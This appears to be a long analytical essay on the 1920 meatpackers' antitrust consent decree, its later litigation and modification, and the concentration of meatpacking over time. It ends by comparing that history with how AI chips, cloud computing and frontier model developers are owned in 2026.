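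Butler's argument about prices was stronger than Cardozo's, which treated low costs as a weapon and did not discuss what shoppers might save. Cardozo was more convincing about the bargain itself, because the packers had given up groceries "with their eyes open" and permanently, whether or not they went on acting together. If the court had let them take back that concession after ten years, the government would have had little reason to settle the next case.

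The *Final Decree on Mandate*, issued by the trial court, the Supreme Court of the District of Columbia, gave the packers until 15 June 1933 to sell their stocks of banned goods and their shares in companies that dealt in them. This time the deadline held. Swift and Armour had to report their progress to the Attorney General every quarter, which the 1920 decree had not required. The new decree let Armour run its fruit plant at Westfield, New York, through the 1932 season, because nearby growers had crops ready to pick and nowhere else to sell them.

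Swift sold its large stake in Libby, McNeill & Libby, and the packers closed or sold their remaining butcher's shops. Hoffman dated full compliance from this period, though elsewhere in the same ruling he wrote that the packers had given up control of the livestock markets before 1930. The dates probably differ because the trustees already held Swift's and Armour's stockyard shares while the two companies were still asking to keep them.

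### The 1948 suit

In 1948 the government sought to break up the packers' meat business, a remedy it had passed over in 1920. Attorney General Tom Clark sued Armour, Swift, Wilson and Cudahy for monopolising the trade in federally inspected meat. Time magazine connected the suit with the election that year and with public anger over meat prices. According to Aduddell and Cain, the government wanted to split the four companies into fourteen.

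The packers persuaded the trial judge that the decree and the rulings that followed it barred the government from using evidence of anything that had happened before the 1930 proceedings. That excluded evidence about the beef pools and the National Packing Company, as well as the Federal Trade Commission's files, which together made up most of the history of collusion. The government dropped the suit in March 1954.

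Hoffman called a consent decree "a double shield" that protects the defendant as well as the public, and theirs gave the packers considerable protection. Aduddell and Cain count twelve antitrust suits against the big packers between 1920 and 1956. Six of them alleged collusion in buying livestock, and none ended in a conviction. The decree was already weak against collusion, and it also made collusion harder to prove. The government could have protected itself with a sentence in the decree reserving the right to use the old evidence. Paragraph 15 reserved a right to sue over some other trades, but not over meatpacking.

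### Hoffman's refusal

Cudahy asked for relief from the decree in 1956, and Swift and Armour soon followed. They wanted to deal in groceries and fresh milk at every level and to sell meat to the public. Wilson did not join them. In 1958 the case moved from Washington to Chicago, where Judge Julius Hoffman heard three and a half months of testimony. The transcript ran to more than 8,000 pages. Hoffman ruled on 12 December 1960, although the published summary of Aduddell and Cain's article gives the date as 1956, the year of the petitions.

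The opposition had changed since 1932. Two associations of smaller meatpackers, from Texas and the western states, now argued against the big companies as friends of the court. They did not want Swift and Armour to own shops where rival packers would struggle to sell their meat.

Both sides accepted Cardozo's opinion as the law but disagreed about what it meant. The packers argued that they could win by showing either that the danger had gone or that the decree caused them hardship, while the government seemed to argue that they had to show both. Hoffman held that need and hardship had to be weighed against each other, so the less the decree was still needed, the less hardship the packers had to prove.

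Hoffman's test strongly favored the government, although it sounds more generous than Cardozo's. He presumed that the decree had rested on sound facts in 1920, though no court had ever found any. The packers carried the whole burden of proof. They could cite changes since 1920, including those the Supreme Court had found insufficient in 1932, but they could not argue that the decree had been a mistake. Hoffman admitted that this approach might "perpetuate a decree that was unwarranted from the beginning". He accepted the risk because, if defendants could easily reopen settlements, settling would only postpone their trials.

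The packers lost on the facts as well, even though they proved that their branch houses had become unsuitable for groceries and would give them no real advantage in distribution. That proof weakened the first of the two dangers in Cardozo's opinion. Swift argued that it also removed the second, price-cutting, because only the cheap network had made that possible. Hoffman replied that the decree had a more basic purpose. According to the complaint, the packers had grown huge by unlawful means, and they had kept their size in exchange for staying out of other trades. He thought the restraint should last as long as they remained huge.

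He also rejected the argument that the sell-offs had worked and so were no longer necessary. By that logic, he said, the Standard Oil trust, which the Supreme Court broke up in 1911, could put itself back together.

Standard Oil is a reasonable ground for refusing to let the packers own grocery companies again, but a weaker one for refusing Cudahy, which by 1956 slaughtered about 2% of the country's livestock. Cudahy's decline weakened the case for restraining it under Hoffman's own test, yet he treated it much like Swift. He also held it against the packers that they could offer shops a full line of goods with shared managers and salesmen. These are ordinary efficiencies, and Butler had wanted shoppers to benefit from them.

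Aduddell and Cain concluded that the ruling cannot be justified on economic grounds. They point out that retailing no longer looked like good business for the packers. Of 31 grocery chains with enough local sales to support a slaughtering and processing plant, only four had one. If combining shops with slaughterhouses had offered a great advantage, more chains would probably have tried it. This also suggests that the retail ban was costing the packers less than they claimed.

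In *Swift & Co. v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Hoffman's decision on 19 June without hearing argument and explained its reasoning in one sentence.

### How Greyhound bought Armour

The decree's weak point was that other companies could buy the packers. In early 1969 General Host, which made and sold many kinds of food, beat the bus company Greyhound in a contest for control of Armour, ending up with about 57% of the shares to Greyhound's roughly one third. The government asked Hoffman to add General Host to the case and forbid the takeover. He refused, because the decree restrained only what Armour did.

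The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in March 1970. Before it could rule, General Host agreed to sell its Armour shares to Greyhound. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated bus companies, had to approve the deal. In the transcript of the later argument, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States of America vs. Armour and Company, and Greyhound Corporation* (1971), the government's lawyer says the companies closed the sale within a couple of hours of that approval. The justices then dismissed the first case as moot, over the government's objection, and the government had to start again against Greyhound.

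Greyhound's catering and restaurant subsidiaries had sales of more than $110 million in 1968. By April 1971 Greyhound owned all of Armour, the two companies had the same chairman, and Greyhound's people held seven of Armour's eleven board seats, so in practice one management ran both a meatpacker and a food retailer.

The government's lawyer, James van R. Springer, told the justices that the decree aimed to keep meatpacking and other food businesses apart, but conceded that as written it provided no remedy for a takeover like this one. He asked for a new order to fill the gap, and compared it with the orders courts had issued against outsiders who interfered with school desegregation.

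Greyhound's lawyer, Edward Foote, replied that an injunction binds only the parties, their agents and people who knowingly help them break it. The government had not accused Greyhound of helping Armour do anything. Foote also cited two earlier cases that the government had let pass. Between 1958 and 1960 the Prince investment interests controlled both Armour and the company that owned the Chicago stockyards. The conglomerate LTV owned most of Wilson as well as a steelmaker, Jones & Laughlin, although structural steel was on the decree's list of banned goods. Springer answered that the government had never approved either arrangement and that steel was hardly central to the decree.

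Justice Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority, found the gap by reading three paragraphs of the decree together. Paragraph 4 restrained only Armour's own acts of "engaging in" the banned trades or "owning" an interest in them, and a subsidiary does not own its parent or sister companies.

Paragraph 5, the natural place to deal with owners, restrained only the individuals whom the government had sued in 1920 and did not mention people or companies that might buy their shares later. It also let those individuals own just under half of a grocery company, which was enough to allow control in practice, so the drafters could not have meant to separate the meat and grocery trades completely.

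Paragraph 3, on the use of branch houses and trucks, bound the packers' "successors and assigns", meaning whoever took over from them. The drafters evidently knew the phrase but left it out of paragraph 5. Marshall thought the government would have had a fairly persuasive case if paragraph 5 had included it.

Justice Douglas, in dissent, interpreted the decree according to its purpose. He reasoned that combining a meatpacker with other food companies posed the same danger whichever one bought the other. A buyer of Armour, he wrote, took on Armour's legal restrictions along with its assets and debts.

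Douglas described the danger correctly, but Marshall's reading was the natural one. Under that reading, the government could still have sued under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, or asked for a change to the decree, but it did neither. When Justice White asked about a Clayton Act suit, Springer said that the dealings between the two companies might be too small to make it an easy case. The government wanted to rely on the decree because, under a structural rule, it would not have to prove any harm from the purchase.

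### From the 1971 bargain to the end

Less than six months after the Greyhound ruling, the government agreed to let the packers back into most of the grocery trade. The U.S. Department of Justice signed the *Stipulation* (1971) with Swift, Armour and Cudahy on 17 November, and the court entered the change on 20 December. The timing suggests that Greyhound's takeover of Armour had made the old ban hard to defend, since Greyhound could sell any food it liked while Swift, which had not been taken over, could not.

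The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Modified and Supplemental Final Judgment* (1971) allowed a packer to make any banned product, or distribute it to resellers and institutions, if it built the business itself. A packer could buy an existing company only if the four largest firms in the trade accounted for at least half of the trade's sales. The company also could not be one of those four or have more than 5% of the market.

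A packer could therefore buy a coffee roaster with 4% of sales if a few big companies dominated the trade, but not if the trade was split among hundreds of small roasters. The rule makes sense if the aim was to create challengers. A small company with a packer's money behind it might take business from the leaders, whereas a purchase in a scattered trade might start to concentrate it. Eleven years after persuading Hoffman that the packers' size made them dangerous to other food companies, the government was prepared to use that size against the leaders in other trades.

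The new terms also addressed the old complaint that packers used meat to push other goods. For ten years after entering a trade, a packer could not require customers to take the new product in order to get another. Nor could it offer to buy a supplier's cartons, for example, on condition that the supplier bought its coffee, or keep lists comparing what it bought from a company with what it sold to that company. These rules on conduct replaced a ban on being in the business, but the retail ban stayed.

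The court changed the decree again in January 1975, lifting its restrictions on 33 products such as cement and nails, according to Aduddell and Cain. A third change followed in January 1980. In October 1981 the parties jointly asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois to end what was left of the decree, and it did so on 23 November. The court gave no reason beyond the parties' agreement and the record before it. Its order lists the 1980 change without describing it.

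In practice, the government's consent mattered more than the legal test. The packers litigated for more than a decade in total between 1924 and 1961 but gained nothing lasting. In 1971 and 1981 they got what they wanted by agreement with the government, without a trial.

The rules have become easier on defendants since then. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the sheriff in Boston wanted to put two prisoners in cells that a consent decree had reserved for one, because the jail population had grown much faster than expected. The lower courts refused, relying on Cardozo's "grievous wrong", but the Supreme Court held that this phrase was not a general rule for consent decrees. A party now has to show a significant change in the facts or the law and propose a revision suited to it. Federal appeals courts have applied this looser test to antitrust decrees, including the one that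 broke up AT&T. A defendant still usually cannot rely on events that it foresaw when it signed. Even today, the packers would probably fail if they cited their lost grocery profits, which they foresaw, but they might well succeed by citing the rise of the supermarket.

In 1979 the Justice Department made ten years the normal length of its decrees. In 2018 it began reviewing nearly 1,300 older judgments that had no expiry date, and courts have since ended many of them at its request.

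With a ten-year limit, the packers' decree would have expired in February 1930, while Swift still held its stake in Libby and Armour still ran its fruit plant. A company under a ten-year order gains from each year it can delay a required sale in court. An AI order with the standard ten-year term would therefore need to start the term when the company completes the sale, or pause it during appeals.

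## Did the decree make the meat trade more competitive?

Meatpacking became much less concentrated while the decree was in force. Most of the change came after 1940 and in beef, and the decree probably had little to do with it. The decree may have had more effect on the grocery trade, but nobody seems to have measured it. Since 1980 a new group of packers has taken a larger share of the meat trade than the four leaders held in 1920.

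### How far the packers' share fell

The usual measure is the four-firm share, the percentage of an industry's output made by its four largest companies. Aduddell and Cain give these percentages for US commercial slaughter:

| Animals | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 49.0 | 48.5 | 43.1 | 36.4 | 23.5 | 19.3 |
| Hogs | 43.8 | 37.5 | 44.3 | 40.9 | 34.9 | 33.1 |
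| Calves | 34.4 | 45.5 | 45.6 | 35.4 | 29.0 | 24.3 |
| Sheep, lambs and goats | 61.8 | 68.1 | 66.1 | 63.6 | 54.7 | 57.5 |

Between 1920 and 1975, the four leading packers' share of cattle fell by more than half, their share of hogs by about a quarter, and their share of sheep very little. Only Swift and Armour were among the four throughout, and from 1957 on, at least one of the four had never signed the decree.

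In his 1960 ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Judge Hoffman tracked the defendants' share of commercial slaughter, counting all species together. Their combined share fell from 47% in 1920 to 38% in 1956. Armour dropped from 19% to 14.5% and Cudahy from 5.1% to 2.2%. Swift, the largest defendant in 1956, grew with the market. Its plants killed 13.2 million animals in 1920 and 22.8 million in 1956, about 17% of the total in both years.

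The packers' share of the industry fell more steeply when measured by sales, from 63% in 1930 to 47% in 1956. Part of the difference probably arose because the packers had begun to sell uncured hams and bellies to other firms instead of curing them.

National shares also make the trade look more competitive than it was for a farmer. In the 1970s the average animal travelled 100 miles or less to slaughter, so a farmer could sell only to nearby packers. In 40 of the 50 states, the state's four largest packers handled at least 65% of the slaughter of every species except lambs. Aduddell and Cain thought the industry as a whole was much more competitive than in 1920, but that local groups of buyers had replaced the old national group and livestock sellers had gained nothing appreciable.

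### Before and after 1933

The leading four packers' share of most species did not fall soon after June 1933, when the packers finally complied with the decree. It should have fallen if the decree had opened up meatpacking. Between 1930 and 1940 their share of cattle slipped by about five points, but their share of hogs rose by almost seven, and their shares of the other species hardly changed. Their share of cattle fell steeply later, between 1940 and 1960.

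The figures for the 1920s conflict. Swift and Armour told the court in 1930 that the defendants' share of all slaughter had fallen from 48% to 36% since the decree. But a table in Justice Butler's dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1932 decision lists each packer's share of national meat and lard output, and those shares add up to 38.2% in 1920 and 38.3% in 1929. The two measures differ, but if the packers had really lost a quarter of their share of slaughter, their share of output should have fallen at least a little. And if the 36% was right, Hoffman's 38% for 1956 would mean that the packers' share rose slightly after they complied.

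One possible defense of the decree is that the stockyard sales needed time to work. Paragraph 13 made each packer keep its plant running for ten years at any yard it sold, which delayed any move to the countryside. That delay fits the date when the leading four's hold on cattle weakened, but it does not explain why they kept their hold on sheep and most of their hold on hogs, which farmers also sold at terminal stockyards.

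The decree may also have stopped the packers from colluding, an effect that four-firm shares cannot measure. By 1930 the government agreed that they were competing with each other, and their positions had begun to shift. Between 1920 and 1929 Swift's share of meat and lard output rose from 13.2% to 15.2%, while Armour's, counting Morris, fell from 15.8% to 14.1%. In the case that ended in 1912, prosecutors had pointed to nearly constant shares as evidence of collusion. Still, figures for two years are weak evidence, and the packers had other reasons to compete. In 1921 they lost about 10% of their net worth. Morris sold out to Armour in 1923, and Wilson went through bankruptcy. None of the government's later suits over collusion in livestock buying ended in a conviction, so it remains unclear whether the collusion stopped or how much there had been.

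### Why cattle and not sheep?

In 1923 packers bought 89.6% of their cattle at terminal stockyards, the big markets at railroad hubs. That share fell to 45.8% by 1960 and 12.9% by 1975. Aduddell and Cain attribute the decline mainly to trucks. A farmer who shipped by truck typically avoided the railroads' charges for feed, water and bedding, chose his own day and could send a few animals at a time. Packers moved their plants closer to the cattle and sent buyers to the farms. By 1975 they bought two thirds of their cattle directly from producers and another fifth at local auctions.

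The decree's strictest rule therefore concerned stockyards, which later lost their importance. Even if the Big Five had kept every yard, by 1975 they could have controlled the sale of at most about one in eight of the country's cattle. An AI order could fail in the same way if it separated chips from clouds just as some other input became the scarce one. That risk is probably greater in AI, because a generation of chips or models lasts a few years, while the terminal yards dominated the livestock trade for more than two decades after 1920.

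But trucks cannot be the whole explanation either. The terminal yards' share of sheep purchases fell from 85.4% to 9.8%, an even more complete shift than for cattle, yet the leading four packers' share of sheep was only about four percentage points lower in 1975 than in 1920. Beef must have differed from sheep in some other way.

One difference was growth in output. Aduddell and Cain's production figures imply that beef output doubled between 1940 and 1960, from about 7.2 billion pounds to 14.7 billion, while pork output grew by about 15% and lamb output fell. They attribute the beef boom mostly to taste, at a time when families were moving to the suburbs and buying steaks to barbecue. If the leading four's share of beef matched their share of cattle, they produced roughly 3.1 billion pounds in 1940 and 3.5 billion in 1960, so newcomers took nearly all the growth. With lamb output falling,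 firms had little reason to build new lamb plants. Veal is an exception, because its output grew about as slowly as pork's but the leading four lost more than a third of their share.

Another difference was federal grading. Government graders stamped beef with a standard quality mark, so a shopkeeper could buy from an unfamiliar packer without relying on a brand such as Swift's. Grading was compulsory during the Second World War and the Korean War, and voluntary otherwise. The Department of Agriculture graded beef, veal and lamb, but not pork, and in peacetime it graded a larger share of beef than of veal or lamb. Pork packers also had to cure and process much of what they sold, whereas a new beef packer could kill cattle, ship the carcasses and sell nothing else. The number of companies slaughtering more than 200,000 pounds of livestock a year rose from 1,106 in 1921 to 2,646 in 1958.

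The decree took the packers out of the market newspaper business, which Aduddell and Cain consider its main contribution to the decline of the terminal markets. But the Department of Agriculture had started sending out livestock prices by wire and radio, so farmers would have had an independent source of news without the decree.

The decree also discouraged the packers from owning refrigerator cars, which they could no longer fill with groceries. In 1920 they owned 92% of the refrigerator cars that carried meat. By 1956 they owned less than 4% of such transport and had closed about half of their 1,120 branch houses. Trucking and chain stores' direct purchases from the plants would have shrunk this network anyway. To the extent that the decree sped up the process, it helped small packers by making the large ones less efficient. That may have brought more competitors into the trade, but it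 is doubtful that meat buyers benefited.

*Beefpacker Concentration*, a bulletin from the Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, attributes the fall in the leading packers' share "perhaps partly" to the decree, but also to better roads and communications, federal grades, the westward movement of livestock and the growth of retail chains. That seems about right for beef, but it seems to overstate the decree's role in hogs and sheep.

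### What slaughter shares leave out

Aduddell and Cain were harsher. In 1981 they concluded from the case that constant change often makes antitrust decisions meaningless and that regulation often deprives society of sensible changes in industry structure. A year later they wrote that the changes in meatpacking were "largely independent" of the decree. They acknowledged that others gave the decree more credit, citing Richard Arnould's 1971 article on packer concentration.

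Their two lessons, that the decree was meaningless and that it prevented something worth having, are hard to reconcile. Both can be true only if the decree did nothing in meat but kept packers from doing something useful in other trades, but their own evidence was that packers had little to gain by running shops.

The case is convincing on meat. But the government wrote the grocery ban to stop the packers from taking over other foods, and slaughter shares would look the same whether or not the ban worked. If the decree kept the packers from dominating canned fruit or breakfast cereal, it succeeded, but there would be no record of that success.

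There is some evidence that the packers would have tried to expand into the banned foods. A 1957 Senate record, which Aduddell and Cain cite, lists 227 acquisitions by the four companies, of which only 63 were meatpackers. Swift alone bought 68 poultry and dairy companies, and Armour bought ten dairy firms as well as poultry processors. The decree allowed the packers to sell those foods, and without its ban on others they would probably have put some of that money into canneries and coffee.

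Buying companies does not amount to dominating a trade, however. Hoffman found that none of the packers' competitors, in meat or in groceries, had combined the two to any substantial degree, although the decree did not stop them. Aduddell and Cain add that no food manufacturer had gone into meatpacking. This suggests that the combination was less valuable than the government had feared. The evidence is imperfect because the other packers were much smaller and had no national network to fill with groceries.

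Before-and-after figures cannot settle the question, because every packer lived through the same wars, roads and supermarkets. A proper test would need a group that the decree left alone, and the decree happens to provide several:

- **Open and closed foods.** The packers kept poultry, butter, eggs and cheese but lost fish, fruit and coffee. If their share and prices rose in the open trades and not in comparable closed ones, the ban probably prevented something similar there.
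- **Sold and unsold stockyards.** The government said the Big Five controlled 22 of the 50 market yards. A researcher could compare what farmers received at those yards with what they received at the other 28, before and after the sales.
- **Towns on and off the network.** Grocery prices in towns that the packers' route cars served could show whether shoppers paid more once the packers stopped delivering groceries.

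Each comparison needs prices from before 1920 as well as after 1933. Likewise, a government that wanted to know later whether an AI separation order had worked would have to start recording prices, waiting times and access terms before the order took effect, including for some companies the order did not cover.

### What the decree cost

The packers argued that the decree had hurt their profits. According to Butler's dissent, the defendants earned 4.55% on their net worth in 1929, while fifteen competitors earned 14.02%.

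The gap between the defendants' earnings and their competitors' is real, but it is almost no evidence of the grocery ban's effect, because the defendants did not fully obey the ban until 1933. The gap was just as wide in 1922, when the defendants earned 0.35% and their competitors 10.87%. Over the ten years from 1920, the defendants averaged about 2.6% and their competitors about 9.2%. These figures also fit badly with the idea of a working monopoly, since companies that controlled the price of both cattle and beef should have earned more than their small rivals.

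Aduddell's figures for later years show no collapse in the packers' profits after they complied. The packers' combined return on net worth was 14.6% in the best year, 1947, and 5.7% in 1956. These figures cannot simply be joined to Butler's, because the two series differ even on whether the packers made or lost money in 1921. At most, Aduddell's figures suggest that any harm to profits was modest.

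The public may have lost something too, because the ban kept four large companies from competing in groceries. In their 1930 petitions the packers said that five grocery chains earned 23% on net worth, against 5% for the packers, and that seven large food companies earned 7% on sales, against 1.3%. The packers probably picked profitable companies for these comparisons. Still, high profits suggest that a trade could use new competitors, and the decree shut out companies with the money and salesmen to enter. Meanwhile the share of grocery sales held by chains, including voluntary and cooperative ones, rose from 60% in 1930 to about 75% when Hoffman ruled.

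Hoffman thought that the loss of three or four potential competitors "can hardly be said to harm the public interest". He was probably right about wholesaling, where the packers themselves had counted 6,000 established grocers. His argument was weaker for packaged foods, where a few large brands led many trades and a challenger needed a lot of money. The government seems to have accepted this by 1971, when it agreed to let the packers buy small companies in concentrated trades. The forced sales did less harm than the loss of potential competitors, because a cannery such as Libby could go on competing under another owner. Shoppers lost whatever the packers would have built or improved, which nobody can now observe.

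### How the trade concentrated again

The court ended the decree in November 1981, just as meatpacking was concentrating again. MacDonald (2024), in *Concentration in U.S. Meatpacking Industry and How It Affects Competition*, reports that the four largest beef packers bought 36% of steers and heifers (young cattle that feedlots fatten for slaughter) in 1980 and 81% in 1995. These figures leave out cows and bulls, so they are not directly comparable with the 19.3% for all cattle in 1975. The four largest hog packers bought 34% of hogs in 1980 and 67% in 2019.

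The end of the decree did not cause this. By 1980 the four largest slaughterers of steers and heifers were IBP (formerly Iowa Beef), MBPXL, Dubuque and Land o'Lakes, and none of them had ever been a defendant. The decree had not stopped packers from buying other packers, as Armour's purchase of Morris showed. In the 1980s the food company ConAgra bought Swift Independent, which had taken over Swift's fresh-meat business. Under the Supreme Court's ruling on Greyhound, the decree would not have prevented that purchase even if still in force.

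The main cause was the size of the plants. IBP led the way in cutting carcasses into smaller pieces at the plant, on an assembly line, and shipping them to shops in boxes. This saved on freight, kept the meat fresh longer and gave buyers more choice. The four largest beef packers' plants handled an average of 417,000 cattle each in 1980 and more than a million in 2002, and the larger volume lowered the cost per animal. Beef consumption grew slowly in those years, so the big plants grew by taking cattle from small ones, many of which closed.

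In 1982 Aduddell and Cain estimated that the smallest efficient cattle plant handled 26,000 to 30,000 head a year, and argued that such small plants kept the trade easy to enter. A 1979 report released by a House committee had warned that large, low-cost packers would drive out small ones. In response, Aduddell and Cain suggested that some policymakers needed "a cram course" in history. The report's forecast turned out to be more accurate. Aduddell and Cain were right that the old decree no longer mattered, but they wrongly assumed that competition would last without it.

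Most of the studies that MacDonald reviews found that packers used their position in the newly concentrated market to pay farmers somewhat less for cattle. They also found that cheaper processing lowered beef prices and so raised demand for cattle, which more than offset the effect of packers' buying power. The gap between what packers paid for cattle and what they received for beef narrowed during the 1980s and 1990s, when concentration was rising fastest.

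After 2015 the gap widened to two or three times its earlier average. MacDonald attributes this to the loss of spare capacity. A packer with an idle line makes money on one more truckload of cattle even at a high price, so it bids hard. By 2016 enough plants had closed that the rest were running extra shifts, and buyers no longer had to compete for every animal. High concentration had done little visible harm for twenty years, but it began to matter once the spare capacity was gone.

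The big plants also needed a steady supply of animals, so packers tied farmers and feedlots to them through contracts or owned the animals. This was a new form of backward integration that the decree's ban on owning stockyards would not have prevented. Similarly, an AI order that only barred a cloud provider from owning a model developer would still let the provider sign the developer to a long exclusive contract.

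Ranchers and cattle feeders have responded by trying to become packers. MacDonald counted seven new beef plants and four expansions announced since 2021, with a combined capacity equal to nearly 13% of the steers and heifers slaughtered in 2022. The federal government has offered grants of up to $25 million a plant, but a plant that can process 1,500 cattle a day costs around $300 million. One of the new companies has an alliance with the country's largest food retailer, which may help it survive, although the 1920 decree tried to prevent such links between packers and retailers.

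The most recent official table, in the Department of Agriculture's report to Congress, *Packers and Stockyards Division* (2024), covers 2021. The four largest packers slaughtered 81% of steers and heifers, 47% of cows and bulls, 65% of hogs and 42% of sheep and lambs. The hog share is well above the 43.8% of 1920, while the sheep share is well below its 1920 level. The Meat Institute, the packers' trade association, replies to critics that the share of fed cattle was already 82% in 1994 and is 81% today. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames rising concentration for recent beef prices, but not to MacDonald's point that the same concentration can do more harm when plants are full.

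### The inquiries of 2026

Most of the current cases against meatpackers concern alleged agreements among rivals, the kind of conduct for which the 1920 decree's remedy was weakest. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Steps Up Agriculture Market Scrutiny Amid Rising Prices* (2026) described a criminal investigation into whether National Beef, Cargill, Tyson and JBS illegally agreed on how they buy cattle from ranchers. In May 2026 the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, confirmed an antitrust inquiry into beef packers and said officials had reviewed more than three million documents, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Confirms Antitrust Probe Into Beef Processors*. An earlier federal inquiry, which began in 2020, reportedly closed in 2025.

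Blanche also announced that the government was close to settling with Agri Stats, a company that collected production and other data from meat companies and sent them reports. The government had alleged that the companies used these reports to raise prices and cut supplies. The alleged arrangement resembles the old beef pools, except that no central bureau set the amounts and each company could adjust its own output after reading about the others'. Under the settlement, Agri Stats is to make its reports available to all buyers and sellers, according to AgWeb's *DOJ, USDA Ramp Up Antitrust Investigation Into “Big 4" Beef Packers*.

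Private plaintiffs are further ahead. In July 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota let cattle sellers sue the four big beef packers as a group (Neeley 2026, *Beef antitrust case moves forward against Big Four*). The sellers' expert estimates that the packers held cattle prices 6.7% below the competitive level between June 2015 and February 2020. The plaintiffs say the packers did this partly by slaughtering fewer animals. This claim is hard to reconcile with MacDonald's finding that plants were adding shifts by 2016, though the packers could still have agreed not to bid against each other.

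The packers' position has now reversed. Cattle are scarce, so packers are paying record prices for them and losing money on every animal they process. Tyson expects its beef business to lose between $350 million and $500 million in fiscal 2026. These losses are roughly what MacDonald's account would predict when plants have spare capacity again, and they make any new collusion harder to detect from prices alone.

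In 1931 Judge Bailey kept the packers out of retailing because he feared they would wipe out independent grocers. Chain stores have since taken most of the independents' trade. In September the Justice Department extended its beef inquiry to eight retailers, including Walmart, Kroger, Costco and Amazon, according to *DOJ expands beef price investigation to Walmart, Costco, Amazon* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Investigators now have to work out whether high beef prices come from the packers or the retailers.

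## Which companies own AI chips, clouds and frontier models, and can they shut out rivals?

By late 2026 Google, Amazon and Microsoft each designed chips, ran one of the three largest clouds and built AI models. They also sold computing to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models compete with theirs. This gives them a motive to shut out rivals, like the one the government saw in packers who owned stockyards. Refusing to serve a rival model developer would probably cost them more than it earned, unless computing was so scarce that they could immediately sell the same capacity to someone else. The clearest refusal so far, Anthropic's treatment of the coding startup Windsurf, came from a model developer rather than a cloud company.

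### Who owns what

Ownership, minority stakes and long contracts give different powers. An owner can tell a business whom to serve. A minority shareholder profits when a company does well but usually cannot give it orders. A long contract commits a buyer and a seller to each other without giving either a share of the other's profits.

The best information is about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it had to publish its main contracts before it went public in November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has made no such filing, so the figures for its contracts are less certain.

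| Company | Main businesses in the chain | Minority stakes | Long computing contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Chips (TPUs), cloud, models (Gemini) | Anthropic | Sells to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Amazon | Chips, cloud, models | Anthropic | Sells to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Chips, cloud, models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Sells to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Meta | Models (Muse), chips for its own use | – | Buys from other companies |
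| SpaceX, with xAI | Cloud, models (Grok) | – | Sells to Anthropic |
| Nvidia | Chips, a small cloud service | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, the cloud provider CoreWeave | – |
| OpenAI | Models (GPT) | The chip designer AMD | Buys from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Models (Claude) | – | Buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and others |
| Alibaba | Chips, cloud, models (Qwen) | – | – |

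Google is the most integrated company on the list. Ramzanali notes in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* that it also owns the leading search engine, a phone operating system and a browser, through which people reach its AI. Amazon and Microsoft also have chip, cloud and model businesses, but their models are weaker. Sources disagree about whether Microsoft has its own models at all. Ramzanali says it does, while Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, says it had no foundation model in April 2026. They probably differ over whether to count models that do not compete with the best.

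Alibaba is also integrated, but it lets anyone download its Qwen models and earns money by running them for customers on its own cloud. A competing cloud can therefore offer Qwen too, but would need Google's agreement to offer Gemini.

### Market shares at each stage

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Amazon's cloud took in $46 billion that quarter (Haranas, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, 2026), about 27% of the total. In the second quarter, Microsoft had 20% of the market (Haranas, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*, 2026), and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67% (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, 2026).

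That is more than the 49% of cattle slaughter that the four leading packers had in 1920. But the cloud providers' positions are changing. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Google gained three percentage points, Amazon lost three, and SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. Anthropic rents most of its computing from others, so the ranking presumably counts what customers pay to use Claude over the internet.

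Cloud spending also covers websites, storage and office software, so it is only a rough guide to AI computing. Signed contracts for AI computing are divided differently. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists about $300 billion each for Oracle and Microsoft and $248 billion for Amazon, or about 19%, 19% and 16% of the $1.57 trillion total. These figures include maximum amounts that buyers may never spend, and all of Oracle's comes from OpenAI. Still, they show that a company outside the three largest clouds, such as Oracle, can win some of the biggest orders.

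Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. Market share is harder to measure for chips than for clouds, because Google and Amazon put many of their chips in their own data centres and sell time on them. These chips compete with Nvidia's but do not appear in chip sales figures.

The leading model company depends on the type of customer. Anthropic had 32% of business use through an API (a connection that lets other software call a model), OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, according to Besanson's figures for April 2026. Barnett (2026) reports in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that ChatGPT had about 75% of American chatbot users in December 2025.

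The two labs that lead these markets grew without owning a large cloud, and Amazon, which owns the largest, is not among the top three sellers of models to businesses. This suggests that owning a cloud is not enough to shut out rival labs. Milder harm is still possible, since Anthropic or OpenAI might have grown faster with better terms, and smaller labs may have fared worse.

### Suppliers that fund their own rivals

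Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in a lab, and that lab has promised to spend far more on their computing.

| Supplier and lab | Supplier's investment | Lab's promised spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | About $10 billion in March 2026, after earlier purchases; up to $20 billion more available | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
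| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion by June 2026; up to $15 billion more available | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion committed since 2019 | About $250 billion | Not public |

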